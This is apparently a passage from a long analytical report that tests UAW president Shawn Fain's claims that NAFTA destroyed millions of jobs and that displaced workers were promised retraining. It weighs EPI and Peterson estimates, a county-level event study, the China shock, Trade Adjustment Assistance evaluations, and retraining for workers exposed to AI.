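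The charge against the union itself concerns its 2023 contracts. The World Socialist Web Site (2024) reported that Stellantis announced nearly 4,000 job cuts in Toledo and Detroit within weeks of ratification. The site says the cuts included temporary workers who had been told by Fain that they would get full-time jobs. Jones (2023), in *No money for anything but war*, reported more than 1,300 job cuts at GM and hundreds of layoffs at Ford in the same weeks.

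The critics' best evidence is a statement by GM chief executive Mary Barra. Days after GM workers ratified their contract, she told investors that the next budget would "fully offset the incremental costs" of the new labour agreements through savings elsewhere, according to the World Socialist Web Site.

The contracts did not necessarily cause the cuts that followed. Sales of electric vehicles were also disappointing, and Barra's savings may not all have come from jobs. But the contracts did not prevent the cuts. If a contract that the union called historic left companies free to lay off thousands of workers, a right to negotiate over AI might not prevent layoffs either.

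White also writes that in 2018 a UAW official helped impose a "Super Competitive Operating Agreement" at GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio. The agreement eliminated thousands of jobs to save the plant, but GM closed the plant anyway.

Another objection is that the union has not changed its habits. The World Socialist Web Site's *UAW white paper "Trade and the American Dream"* (2026) says that while the union was publishing its case against NAFTA, it was pushing through an agreement that allowed a truck plant in Springfield, Ohio, to close. Toly Rinberg, who is less hostile, credits Fain with reviving ambitious contract campaigns but thinks a long culture of collaboration with management has left the union weak. He writes that the companies are restructuring faster than the union can build power.

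Rinberg wants workers to fight for control over what plants make, with public money to buy affordable electric cars and public transport. He doubts that winning in 2028 would be enough. Even if a strike restored retirement benefits, he expects it to return assembly jobs to roughly their pre-2008 standard, for fewer workers and probably at lower real wages.

Fain told the June convention that the union had "gone from defense to offense". As evidence, the UAW says that when Stellantis tried to back out of its promise to reopen its Belvidere plant, the union threatened a national strike and helped force out the chief executive. It also credits the 2023 contracts with a "UAW bump", a rise in pay across the car industry that reached non-union workers too. It concedes that car workers' real wages are still 18% lower than before NAFTA and says that no single contract can undo decades of bad policy.

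The contracts provide pay and benefits for laid-off workers. According to a list of terms reposted by the IWW, a small radical union, they also include a year of health cover after an indefinite layoff and, at Stellantis, a moratorium on outsourcing. A commentary in Common Dreams defends the strategy behind the contracts. German workers hold half the board seats at the engineering company Siemens, where their union won an agreement ruling out compulsory layoffs. American workers have no such seats, so the UAW is trying to get similar power through the right to strike.

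Fain can easily rebut the charge that he excuses employers, since he attacks them in almost every speech. He can also point to the union's trade proposals, which include a wage floor for manufacturing and enforceable union rights in all three countries. The socialists' criticism of his remedy is stronger, since tariffs would not stop a carmaker from replacing its workers with robots.

### The facts on which the sides part

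Evidence can help show how many factory jobs NAFTA eliminated, but it can't settle whether a union should put its own country's workers first or who ought to own a factory. If the agreement caused only a small part of the factory job losses since 1993, the economists are right that Fain blames the wrong cause, and the socialists can make the same objection. If it caused a large part, his warning has a precedent.

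Thompson's case and the economists' both depend on displaced workers being able to move into new work, so retraining matters to both. Dimon's admission doesn't explain why the earlier effort failed. The programme may have been too small or too hard to get into, which could be fixed. But if laid-off factory workers rarely gain much even from well-run retraining, the promise of it is no more reliable now than it was in 1993.

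The way to test the carmakers' argument is to compare employment at plants that install AI and robots with employment at similar plants that don't. The carmakers could still be right if each car took fewer workers to build, provided sales held up. Safer jobs would not refute Fain if there were far fewer of them.

Fain's alarm and Slok's optimism both depend on AI being like the earlier trade shock. David Autor, one of the economists who named the China shock, rejects that comparison. According to Fortune, he said that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock" because it will displace particular functions within jobs, not whole industries or regions. He still expects AI to displace jobs and thinks it may change work more than Chinese imports did. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the wider disagreement about AI and jobs to uncertainty about when AI will be able to do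 many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

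## How many American jobs NAFTA cost

Fain's "millions of jobs" is well above any estimate of the jobs lost to NAFTA alone. Donald Trump made the same claim in 2018, and in *Donald Trump says NAFTA killed millions of jobs. That's not proven*, Jacobson (2018) looked for a study to support it and found none. The highest figure he found, about 850,000, came from Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), which gets about a quarter of its funding from unions, according to PolitiFact. Scott has long criticized NAFTA, but he told Jacobson that Trump's claim was "not only wrong, but a vast overstatement".

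Fain's claim is stronger if he means all the trade deals since 1993, or if he is counting layoffs without subtracting the jobs that exports created. It is stronger still for particular places, some of which lost many jobs and did not regain them.

### The figures in circulation

The UAW puts manufacturing job losses since 1993, from all causes, at 4.2 million, based on a Bureau of Labor Statistics series. At one point, its white paper describes these as jobs in durable goods, which are only part of manufacturing, but the footnote cites the series for the whole sector. The UAW's *Background on the USMCA* gives a higher figure, "nearly 5 million", without a source, and attributes the losses to free trade in general.

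Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to NAFTA, uses the same government series more carefully. Its *NAFTA's Legacy* (2019) cautions that "obviously" NAFTA did not cause all of the losses, since the trade deficit with China soared after 2000.

Another common figure, about 950,000, is Public Citizen's total from government records. The Labor Department certifies groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to trade. Public Citizen adds up the certified workers whose jobs were lost to imports from Canada and Mexico or to factories moving there. The 950,000 figure appears in *NAFTA's Legacy* (2019), a fact sheet from the steelworkers' union (USW) that is almost identical to Public Citizen's own, which gives 980,000. Public Citizen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Database* now has just over 1 million.

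This count has errors in both directions. It misses workers who didn't know about the programme or didn't apply, and the rules excluded many kinds of worker in NAFTA's first decade. But it may also include workers who kept their jobs or quickly found others, because the department certified whole groups at a plant. Certification doesn't prove that NAFTA caused a job loss, since some factories would have moved to Mexico anyway, as some had before 1994. The count also doesn't subtract the jobs that exports to Mexico created.

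The figure closest to Fain's comes from economists who defend the agreement. Roughly four million Americans lose their jobs involuntarily even in a good year. *NAFTA at 20*, a brief by Hufbauer, Cimino and Moran for the pro-trade Peterson Institute, attributed about 5% of those losses, perhaps 200,000 a year, to expanded trade with Mexico, according to Conversable Economist's *NAFTA Turns 20* (2014). Over twenty years that would be four million layoffs, though the annual number was probably lower in the early years, when there was less trade.

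"Millions" may be defensible as a count of people who at some point lost a job to trade with Mexico. But Fain said that NAFTA "destroyed" the jobs, and most listeners would take that to mean the country now has millions fewer jobs. That claim is not defensible, because other jobs appeared over the same years, some of them in export industries.

### How a trade deficit becomes a job count

The white paper's figure of nearly 700,000 jobs comes from *Heading South* (Scott 2011), which inferred it from the trade deficit with Mexico rather than by counting workers.

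He began with the value of trade in 2010, when Americans bought $228.8 billion of goods from Mexico and sold Mexico $131.6 billion of American-made goods. He left out foreign goods that only passed through the United States on their way to Mexico, since making them employs no Americans.

He then divided both totals among 202 industries and used a model of how many workers each industry and its suppliers need to produce a given value of output. He estimated that the exports supported 791,900 American jobs. Making the imports in American factories would have supported 1,474,800, or about one job for every $155,000 of goods. The difference is 682,900 jobs. Scott assigned all of them to the years since NAFTA because the United States had a small surplus with Mexico in 1993.

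| Year | Exports to Mexico | Imports from Mexico | Jobs supported by exports | Jobs displaced by imports | Net jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $68.4bn | $85.0bn | 523,700 | 626,300 | 102,600 |
| 2000 | $100.4bn | $134.7bn | 767,100 | 966,700 | 199,600 |
| 2007 | $119.4bn | $210.2bn | 780,700 | 1,347,200 | 566,500 |
| 2010 | $131.6bn | $228.8bn | 791,900 | 1,474,800 | 682,900 |

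About 415,000 of the 682,900 jobs were in manufacturing, including 108,000 in vehicles and parts. The rest were in other industries, such as those that supply factories.

Scott has published several such counts, which differ mainly in the years and countries they cover. *The High Price of ‘Free’ Trade* counted 879,280 jobs lost by 2002 through trade with Mexico and Canada, and EPI's total for both countries was about a million by 2004. The Canadian dollar then rose, and by 2010 the deficit with Canada in non-oil goods had almost vanished, so Scott stopped treating Canada as a significant source of losses. His count for Mexico alone reached about 850,000 by 2013.

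### Why economists dispute the method

The Canadian episode shows that these counts don't isolate the effect of a treaty. The job losses attributed to trade with Canada mostly disappeared when the currency rose, though NAFTA's terms for Canada had not changed. The deficit with Mexico also shrank during the recession that began in 2007, as Americans bought less. This method therefore attributes fewer lost jobs to trade with Mexico during the period when American workers were losing the most jobs overall.

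The method also assumes that American factories would have made whatever the United States bought from Mexico. Scott states that he holds "all else equal". But without NAFTA, an American carmaker might have bought its wiring from another low-wage country, or paid the tariff and bought it from Mexico anyway. Some buyers would have gone without a new car if it had cost more. In each case, American employment would have risen by less than the method implies.

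It is also uncertain how much of the deficit NAFTA caused. Mexico's currency collapsed at the end of 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper for Americans and American goods more expensive for Mexicans. Scott accepts that the crisis held back American exports, but argues that the agreement may have helped to cause it, because speculative money poured into Mexico before the signing. He also points to foreign investment in Mexico, which rose from an average of 1% of the country's output before NAFTA to 2.9% afterwards. Because companies need time to build factories, this could explain why more than two-thirds of his total arose after 2000, when nearly all the tariffs were gone. But such a lag also leaves more years in which other things could have affected the deficit.

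The free-market Cato Institute objects that Scott ignores the offsetting benefits of trade. The dollars Americans spend on imports beyond what they earn from exports return as foreign investment, which lowers interest rates and creates jobs. Cheaper imports leave households with more to spend on other things and cut costs for businesses that use imported parts. Cato also compares Scott's average of about 40,000 jobs lost a year with the 300,000 or more Americans who file for unemployment insurance in a typical week, which is more than 40,000 a day.

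Scott concedes part of this. He describes only 116,400 of the 682,900 jobs as likely losses to the economy as a whole, because they disappeared between 2007 and 2010, when other work was scarce. In better years, other industries could hire the people who lost their jobs, but Scott objects that the new work, often in shops or home health care, paid less.

The Cato Institute's remaining argument is weaker. The institute notes that the economy added 15 million jobs between 1994 and 1998, including 700,000 in manufacturing. Those gains are evidence against the claim that NAFTA caused an immediate national collapse, but the late 1990s were a boom, and manufacturing might have added more jobs without the agreement.

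Some estimates of how trade deals affect jobs count only exports. The US Chamber of Commerce, for instance, found that 14 trade deals supported 5.4 million jobs, most of them because of NAFTA, according to Jacobson. The Economic Policy Institute reasonably objects that exporting 1,000 cars to Mexico gives Americans work building them, but importing 1,000 cars that the United States could have built takes that work away. An estimate that counts only exports or only imports is worse than Scott's, which counts both.

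Economists who subtract can still disagree widely. Brad DeLong put the jobs displaced at 350,000, half of Scott's number. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Brad Delong’s Case for NAFTA*, Scott attributes most of the gap to their different estimates of the trade balance. He also rejects DeLong's suggestion that export jobs are better, having found that jobs displaced by Mexican imports paid $813 a week and jobs supported by exports to Mexico paid $799. The difference is small enough that it gives little support to either side.

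Scott's figure of 682,900 is a reasonable estimate of how many American workers it would take to make the goods behind the deficit, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how many fewer jobs the country had because of NAFTA.

### What happened in the counties most exposed to Mexico

A better way to find out what NAFTA did is to compare places it affected a lot with places it hardly affected. Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright did this in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, circulated in 2021 and published in 2024.

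They first had to measure how vulnerable each county was. A county was in danger if many of its people worked in an industry where Mexico was a strong exporter and where a tariff had been keeping Mexican goods out. The four economists measured Mexico's strength in an industry by comparing its share of world exports in that industry with its share of world exports in general. A value above 1 means that Mexico did unusually well. The vulnerability of a county is then:

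*sum of (local jobs × Mexico's strength × tariff) ÷ sum of (local jobs × Mexico's strength)*

Both sums cover every industry in the county, and the figures are all from 1990, before anyone could have reacted to the agreement. The result is an average tariff that gives more weight to industries with many local workers and strong Mexican rivals.

An imaginary county, for example, has 1,000 clothing workers and 3,000 machinery workers. Mexico's strength is 1.5 in clothing and 0.5 in machinery, and the tariffs are 12% and 2%. The top of the fraction is 180 for clothing plus 30 for machinery, and the bottom is 1,500 for each. The county's vulnerability is therefore 210 ÷ 3,000, or 0.07, which is close to the average of 0.077 for the most vulnerable quarter of real counties. The least vulnerable quarter averaged 0.003.

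Next they followed employment in 2,924 counties, home to 98% of the population, from the mid-1980s onwards. For each year they estimated how far employment had moved from its 1993 level in vulnerable counties compared with elsewhere. This method, called an event study, can show whether the vulnerable counties were already falling behind in the 1980s, in which case NAFTA could not be the explanation. The gap opened only in 1994 and kept widening.

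By 2000, employment in the most vulnerable quarter had fallen by 3.8 to 7.2 log points relative to the least vulnerable, depending on the method used to account for other influences (a log point is roughly 1%). The American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) summarizes the published result as a drop of roughly 6%. In the working paper, the loss is 1.8 to 3.4 jobs for every 100 working-age residents.

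The economists tested whether other factors could explain the result. Allowing for Chinese competition or for manufacturing's share of a county's employment made little difference. Allowing for the share of residents with a degree shrank the effect most but left it large. They also considered the collapse of the Mexican currency, which made all Mexican goods cheaper, including those that had never faced a tariff. If the currency had caused the losses, counties that competed with those goods should have suffered too. Instead, the losses were concentrated in counties that competed with goods that had faced tariffs.

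In a September 1993 letter, 283 economists dismissed talk of an exodus of jobs to Mexico as "without basis". They argued, among other things, that tariffs would fall too gradually to cause job losses, but NAFTA eliminated half of all tariffs on Mexican goods in its first year.

The losses lasted because people didn't move away. The population of the vulnerable counties kept pace with the rest of the country through at least 2008, although textbook economics predicts that workers will leave a place with no jobs. Government help made up for little of the damage. Petitions for TAA covered about 5% of the lost jobs, even by the highest estimate. New awards of disability insurance, which pays people whose health keeps them from working, came to less than a tenth of the number of jobs lost. *Trading Goods for Lives* also found a rise in death rates.

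This is the strongest evidence for Fain's account, but it mostly concerns workers outside his union. The industries that lost the most protection were textiles, clothing, shoes and leather, and the most vulnerable counties were disproportionately in the South. Before NAFTA, those counties were poorer, less educated and less white than average. The ordinary American tariff on cars is only 2.5%, which the UAW complains is so low that carmakers often pay it instead of following the USMCA's rules. Most car towns will therefore appear fairly safe on a measure based on tariffs.

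They may still have been hurt by NAFTA. Its protections for investors mattered more for an engine plant than for a sewing shop, and a method based on tariffs can't measure their effect. By Scott's method, the damage was much further north, and Michigan lost the largest share of its jobs. Scott's method covers the car industry, which the tariff method tells us little about, but it provides weaker evidence that NAFTA caused the losses.

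### The "angry working class"

The anger that Fain blamed on NAFTA shows in how the vulnerable counties voted. Before NAFTA, they were the most Democratic of the four groups in U.S. House elections, with only 38% of their votes going to Republicans. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Republican share had risen about 4.4 percentage points more than in the least vulnerable counties. By 2000, they voted at least as Republican as the rest of the country.

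Some of this happened too early for lost jobs to explain it. The four economists used a survey that questioned about 750 people in 1992 and again in 1994, and about a quarter of them moved towards the Republicans in that time. People who had said in 1992 that they wanted limits on imports were 8 percentage points more likely than others to make that move, and the difference held after allowing for their views on abortion, gay people in the military and health reform. By late 1994 the agreement had been in force for less than a year, so these voters seem to have been reacting more to what Clinton had done than to any effect on their own lives.

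In his interview with the American Economic Association, Wright distinguished two reactions. People who followed politics "were very angry at the NAFTA vote", and the unions felt let down by the president they had finally got into the White House. The second reaction came more slowly, as the economic damage spread and voters blamed whoever was in power.

So Fain is right about the anger, but "working class" is too broad. Wright says NAFTA did not turn Black Southerners into Republicans, though many lived in the counties it hit. Among voters who wanted import limits, the shift was larger for those who opposed abortion or went to church every week. Many of them had agreed with Republicans about most things except trade, and NAFTA removed their reason for staying with the Democrats. A swing of 4.4 points to the other main party is large for an American election, but it is milder than Fain's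 phrase "ready to burn it all down" suggests.

The size of the job losses did not determine how voters reacted either. Research on competition from China, which eliminated more jobs, has had mixed results, and one study even found that exposed counties became more Democratic. The four economists suspect that NAFTA mattered more to voters because it was so widely known. It dominated Ross Perot's presidential campaign, which won 19% of the vote in 1992, and television news covered trade and jobs far more in 1992 and 1993 than when Congress eased trade with China.

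### Why the national effect looks so small

Economists who estimate NAFTA's effect on the United States as a whole find that it was very small. They usually measure welfare, meaning what people's incomes can buy after prices have adjusted. Choi and her co-authors cite an estimate that NAFTA raised welfare by 0.08% in the United States and 1.31% in Mexico, and lowered it by 0.06% in Canada. Raphael Auer, Barthélémy Bonadio and Andrei Levchenko estimate that revoking NAFTA would lower American welfare by about 0.2%, with much larger effects in particular sectors. For an American household that spends $60,000 a year, the two estimates come to roughly $50 and $120 a year.

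The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service similarly concluded that NAFTA's net overall effect on the economy "appears to have been relatively modest", according to Jacobson. One reason is that trade within North America is only about 6% of the American economy, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

This is consistent with the losses in the vulnerable counties. Imagine a country of 100 counties with 10,000 jobs each. A trade deal eliminates 6% of the jobs in ten counties, or 6,000, and employment in the other ninety grows by 0.7%, or 6,300. The country gains 300 jobs overall. Hardly anyone in the ninety counties would notice the growth or connect it with the deal, but most people in the ten would know someone who had lost their job.

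Nobody can turn the county results into a national total, because an event study compares places with one another and leaves out any effect that was the same everywhere. A relative loss of 6% could mean that vulnerable counties lost jobs, or that their employment stayed flat while it grew in other counties. Choi told the American Economic Association that the study does not show whether NAFTA was good for the economy as a whole, and that other research suggests a small net gain.

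A national average also combines the few dollars one family saved with the wages another family lost, as if they were the same family. The winners mostly did not compensate the losers in the vulnerable counties, though an economist can reply that they could have done so and still come out ahead.

### China, machines and recessions

The timing suggests that events after 2000, rather than NAFTA, caused most of the loss of 4.2 million manufacturing jobs. Manufacturing employment rose in NAFTA's first five years, when tariffs on Mexican goods were falling fastest. It then fell by 5.6 million between 2000 and February 2011, according to Scott. Those years included two recessions, one of them the worst since the 1930s, and growing competition from China.

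Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and in 2004 China overtook Mexico as the leading low-wage source of American imports. Using the same method as for Mexico, EPI estimated that trade with China eliminated 3.2 million American jobs between 2001 and 2013. Work by the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, which does not rely on the trade deficit, suggests a loss of over 1 million, according to PolitiFact. Scott told Jacobson that NAFTA's impact was much smaller than China's. Mexico also lost nearly 650,000 jobs to Chinese competition over two decades, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, as its textile, shoe and computer factories closed.

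Fain blamed "bad trade deals" as well as NAFTA, according to the Miami Herald, so a version of his claim can be defended by including jobs lost to trade with China. EPI's figures for Mexico and China add up to about four million jobs by 2013. Someone who rejects EPI's method and uses the lower estimate for China can still reach a million or more. A careful person could therefore say that trade eliminated millions of jobs, though this would have to mean jobs in the industries that competed with imports.

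The UAW also links NAFTA to the jobs lost to China. Its white paper describes the agreement as the model for investor rights that later went into world trade rules and encouraged companies to move production to China. Wright's remark that the pattern of the China shock "really started with NAFTA" gives this some support, but he means that the same kind of damage had begun earlier in similar places. He does not say that one deal led to the other, and it is hard to believe that China would have stayed poor and closed if Congress had rejected NAFTA.

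Some economists, and business groups that defend trade with China, have argued that factories shed workers mainly because automation made them more productive. PolitiFact reports that studies find automation had a significant effect, but a much smaller one than trade with China, and that newer work casts doubt on how the productivity figures were calculated. The effects of automation and trade are also difficult to separate, because a factory facing cheap imports may automate to survive, and the jobs it cuts could be attributed to either.

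### The Rust Belt before NAFTA

The Rust Belt is older than NAFTA. American manufacturing employment peaked in 1979. The term "Rust Belt" caught on after the 1984 presidential campaign, in which the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, accused Ronald Reagan of turning the industrial Midwest into a "rust bowl".

The UAW's white paper contains some of this earlier history. In 1979, Congress rescued Chrysler with up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees. Since the 1960s, a Mexican programme had let foreign companies own factories near the border, known as maquiladoras, and the United States charged very little duty on what they sent back. By the early 1990s, the Detroit companies and their suppliers owned dozens of these factories. NAFTA made manufacturing in Mexico less risky and more attractive, but the companies already knew how to do it.

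Fain could fairly say that NAFTA worsened the Midwest's decline. The United States lost 17% of its car assembly plants between 1994 and 2016, while the number in Mexico nearly doubled. Some closures followed the recession and the loss of buyers to foreign brands, and some carmakers moved work to the American South instead of Mexico.

Scott estimated that by 2010 the deficit with Mexico had displaced 43,600 jobs in Michigan, 34,900 in Ohio and 24,400 in Indiana. That was 1% of all employment in Michigan, the hardest-hit state in the country, and less in the other two. Half of the twenty hardest-hit congressional districts were in Michigan, but no district there lost more than 1.3% of its jobs. The share could be many times higher in a single town that lost its only large factory.

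## The promise that displaced workers would be retrained

"We were also told we'd get retrained," Fain said at the April press conference, according to the Miami Herald. Clinton had promised retraining, and Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) already existed to provide it. Most people who lost jobs to trade never went through the program, which supports Fain on the main point. Two careful studies disagree about whether retraining helped the minority who got it.

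### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

The idea came from David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, who in 1954 proposed federal help for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The trade commission he sat on voted it down 16 to 1. President Kennedy revived it in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which offered income support and free training alongside lower tariffs. Nobody received anything for more than six years. Workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss, and officials approved none of the first 26 applications.

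Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. According to Equitable Growth, the Reagan administration approved fewer than 15% of applications in 1981 and 1982, down from 81% in 1980. Unions had been calling the programme "burial insurance" since the 1970s.

The law that put NAFTA into effect created NAFTA-TAA, a special branch of Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost jobs to Mexico and Canada, according to *NAFTA-TAA Program* (1997) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Congress merged the branch into the main programme in 2002.

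Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes how the claims process worked. Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state job centre filed a petition within a year of the layoff. A Labor Department investigator then asked the company for confidential data, with a subpoena if necessary, to find out whether imports had cut its sales or it had moved production abroad. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant within a roughly three-year window could claim, no matter who had filed, but each worker had to make their own claim.

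Under the 2002 rules, a worker first drew ordinary unemployment insurance, usually for 26 weeks. The programme then paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks to people who were training, had finished training or had a waiver. People still in training could get a further 52 weeks. The programme also paid for up to two years of job training and covered 65% of the cost of health insurance through a tax credit. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. According to Hyman's figures, the median recipient between 2001 and 2016 got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in income support.

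These terms were fairly generous for workers who qualified, but many did not. Workers at an affected factory's suppliers could not claim under the main programme until 2002, and service workers could not until 2009. The UAW complains that even when a carmaker moved a whole plant to Mexico, only workers directly involved in production could qualify. Towns got very little help. A separate fund for counties that lost jobs to NAFTA took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in all.

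The programme's legal authority ran out in 2022, and Congress did not renew it. The government has been unable to certify new petitions since 1 July of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting, and the law barred officials from investigating them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Its examples include 1,400 workers at Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, in Illinois.

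### How many people it reached

In the six fiscal years from 1997 to 2002, 29,096 people entered training through the NAFTA branch, according to the department's table of *NAFTA Transitional Adjustment Assistance Program Activities*. The government paid relocation allowances to 915 people. About 11,000 people entered training in the three years to 2000, while the Economic Policy Institute's disputed count of jobs displaced by trade with Mexico rose by 97,000. The training figures may slightly understate how many displaced workers trained, because some petitions fell under both programmes and some of the workers they covered may have trained under the main one.

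The main programme, TAA, didn't reach most of the workers displaced by the China shock either. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. It reports that from 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

The gap may have fed the anger Fain described. The political scientist Yotam Margalit, whose work Equitable Growth summarises, found that in the 2004 election voters punished the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had turned down a larger share of the workers who applied for help.

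GAO (2000) reported that the two programmes had spent more than $1.3 billion in five years and that 75% of the workers who left them had found jobs, many at far lower pay than before. The 75% figure doesn't measure the training's effect, because some of those workers would have found jobs without it.

### The study that found large losses

The Labor Department commissioned the research firm Mathematica to find out what would have happened to TAA's participants without the programme. Everyone who qualified had a right to TAA, so Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, could not assign people to it at random. They matched each participant with unemployed manufacturing workers from the same area who had not qualified but were similar in age, education, earlier pay, years in the job, union membership and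 many other respects. They then followed about 2,000 participants and 1,800 matched workers for four years after they lost their jobs, mostly in 2005 and 2006.

Participants in the programme trained more than their matches but did not earn more. Two-thirds of them trained, compared with 27% of the matches, and they spent an average of 49 weeks in training, compared with 6. About half gained a credential.

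| Year after job loss | Weeks worked, participants | Weeks worked, matched workers | Earnings, participants | Earnings, matched workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,100 | $15,700 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,600 | $22,600 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,500 | $21,000 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,900 | $19,200 |

Over the four years, participants earned $37,133 less than their matches, and the extra benefits did not make up the difference. Only 37% of those who trained for a particular occupation later worked in it. Including the cost of the services, the study estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen used the results to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

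### The study that found large gains

Hyman, an economist, used the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Supervisors assigned cases largely by who had time, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other cases that were approved. He then used records on about 300,000 displaced workers to compare the later earnings of those whose petitions went to lenient investigators with the earnings of those whose petitions went to strict ones.

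Suppose that lenient investigators approve 70% of petitions and strict ones 40%, and that workers who were assigned a lenient investigator later earn $1,500 a year more on average. The choice of investigator changed the decision for 30 of every 100 workers, so the whole difference in earnings must come from them. Approval therefore raises their earnings by an average of $1,500 ÷ 0.3, or $5,000 a year.

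Those numbers are invented, but the result is about the size of Hyman's. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who weren't approved. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from being employed more of the time. The yearly advantage shrank and was gone by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer.

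The benefit to society is less certain. Hyman estimated a yearly return of 0% to 9.1% on the spending, depending on how much the taxes that fund it harm the economy.

### Why the two studies disagree

People who find a good job quickly don't sign up for two years of training. If TAA's participants had already looked for work and failed, they would have earned less than the workers they were matched with even without the training. Schochet and colleagues checked this by comparing only people who had used up their unemployment insurance. Among them, participants were more likely than non-participants to be in work by the end of the fourth year and earned about the same. The researchers treated this as the most favourable estimate, since some people use up their insurance because they are training.

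They also compared everyone who qualified for TAA, whether or not they used it, with similar workers who did not qualify. This should remove much of the difference between people who sign up and people who don't. The losses were half as large in this comparison, so self-selection is probably not the whole explanation. The participants' plants and trades may also have been doing worse than the matching could detect. Hyman's method deals with this better, because all his workers came from plants that had petitioned for help, and he compared them within narrow industries.

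The length of the studies also matters, because a four-year study covers nearly all the cost of a long course but only the start of any benefit. But the workers Hyman studied pulled ahead soon after training, while those in Mathematica's study were still $3,300 a year behind in the fourth year.

The recession that began in December 2007 explains some of that. Many of the trainees in Mathematica's study finished their courses during the recession, when the workers they were matched with had already been back at work for some time. Among people who lost their jobs in 2006 or later, when both groups had to look for work in the recession, the study found no loss of earnings in the fourth year.

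The two studies found opposite results in areas with high unemployment. Mathematica found losses in the fourth year only in rural areas and places with high unemployment. Hyman found that the gains were nearly twice as large in counties with high unemployment. Approval made workers there about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. Mathematica's participants hardly moved. One plausible reason is that leaving a depressed town helps only if jobs are available somewhere else, and in 2008 and 2009 they mostly were not.

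Hyman's evidence of cause and effect is better, but it covers a narrower group. His method captures only borderline petitions, on which investigators could disagree, and a petition from a plant that had plainly moved to Mexico would rarely be borderline. His earnings data leave out Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin. He also excluded anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in a year, which probably removes many experienced assembly workers at the Detroit Three. So his study shows that retraining can pay off, but is weak evidence that it would have done so for the people Fain represents.

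Wage supplements may help older workers more than retraining does. Mathematica found that the earnings losses persisted among older participants but faded among younger ones. Equitable Growth describes a later study in which Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff for TAA's wage supplement. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the supplement brought the government more revenue than it cost.

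### Retraining for a job that AI may also take

Retraining helps only if workers can find jobs that use their new skills, and AI might take those jobs too. TAA's history gives this objection some support. From 2001 to 2007, its trainees most often prepared to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Office clerks are now among the workers most exposed to AI, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), and software can transcribe speech. Hyman suspected that the advantage of the trainees he studied faded because their new skills went out of date.

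*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It compares jobseekers who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act with similar jobseekers who got only help with their search, using records of about 108,000 courses of training. The Act is the main federal training programme and pays the full cost of courses for people who qualify. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,470 a quarter from training. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive job gained less, about $1,040.

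In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to people moving into jobs less exposed to AI.

Retraining can be worthwhile even if the new job doesn't last forever. If a course costs a worker $10,000 in lost pay, as in Hyman's study of TAA, a raise of $3,000 a quarter recovers it in ten months, and a raise of $1,000 a quarter recovers it in two and a half years. So the objection is not yet decisive for office workers. It would be if AI reached their new jobs before they had recovered the lost pay, and data ending in 2024 cannot rule that out.

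The results also likely overstate the benefits of retraining. The August 2025 version counted only people with earnings in all three quarters before training and all three after it, which leaves out anyone who trained and found no work. Nine months of follow-up is too short to show whether the gains fade. Most of the gains came in recent years, when employers were short of workers, whereas mass displacement by AI would presumably leave too few jobs.

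The objection is stronger for car workers. The study's measures of exposure mostly capture mental work, so the "safe" occupations include movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers. Makers of warehouse robots and driverless vehicles hope to automate much the same kinds of job. An office clerk who retrains as a truck driver at least gets away from the kind of AI that threatens office work, but a laid-off assembly worker who does so may be moving from one job threatened by robots to another.

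Many workers exposed to AI could probably change jobs if other jobs were available. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 300 occupations on how well placed their workers are to find new work. Of the 34.7 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are better placed than the median worker. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed. They make up only about 2.5% of the workforce the study covers, but that is still many times the number of people TAA trained in any year.

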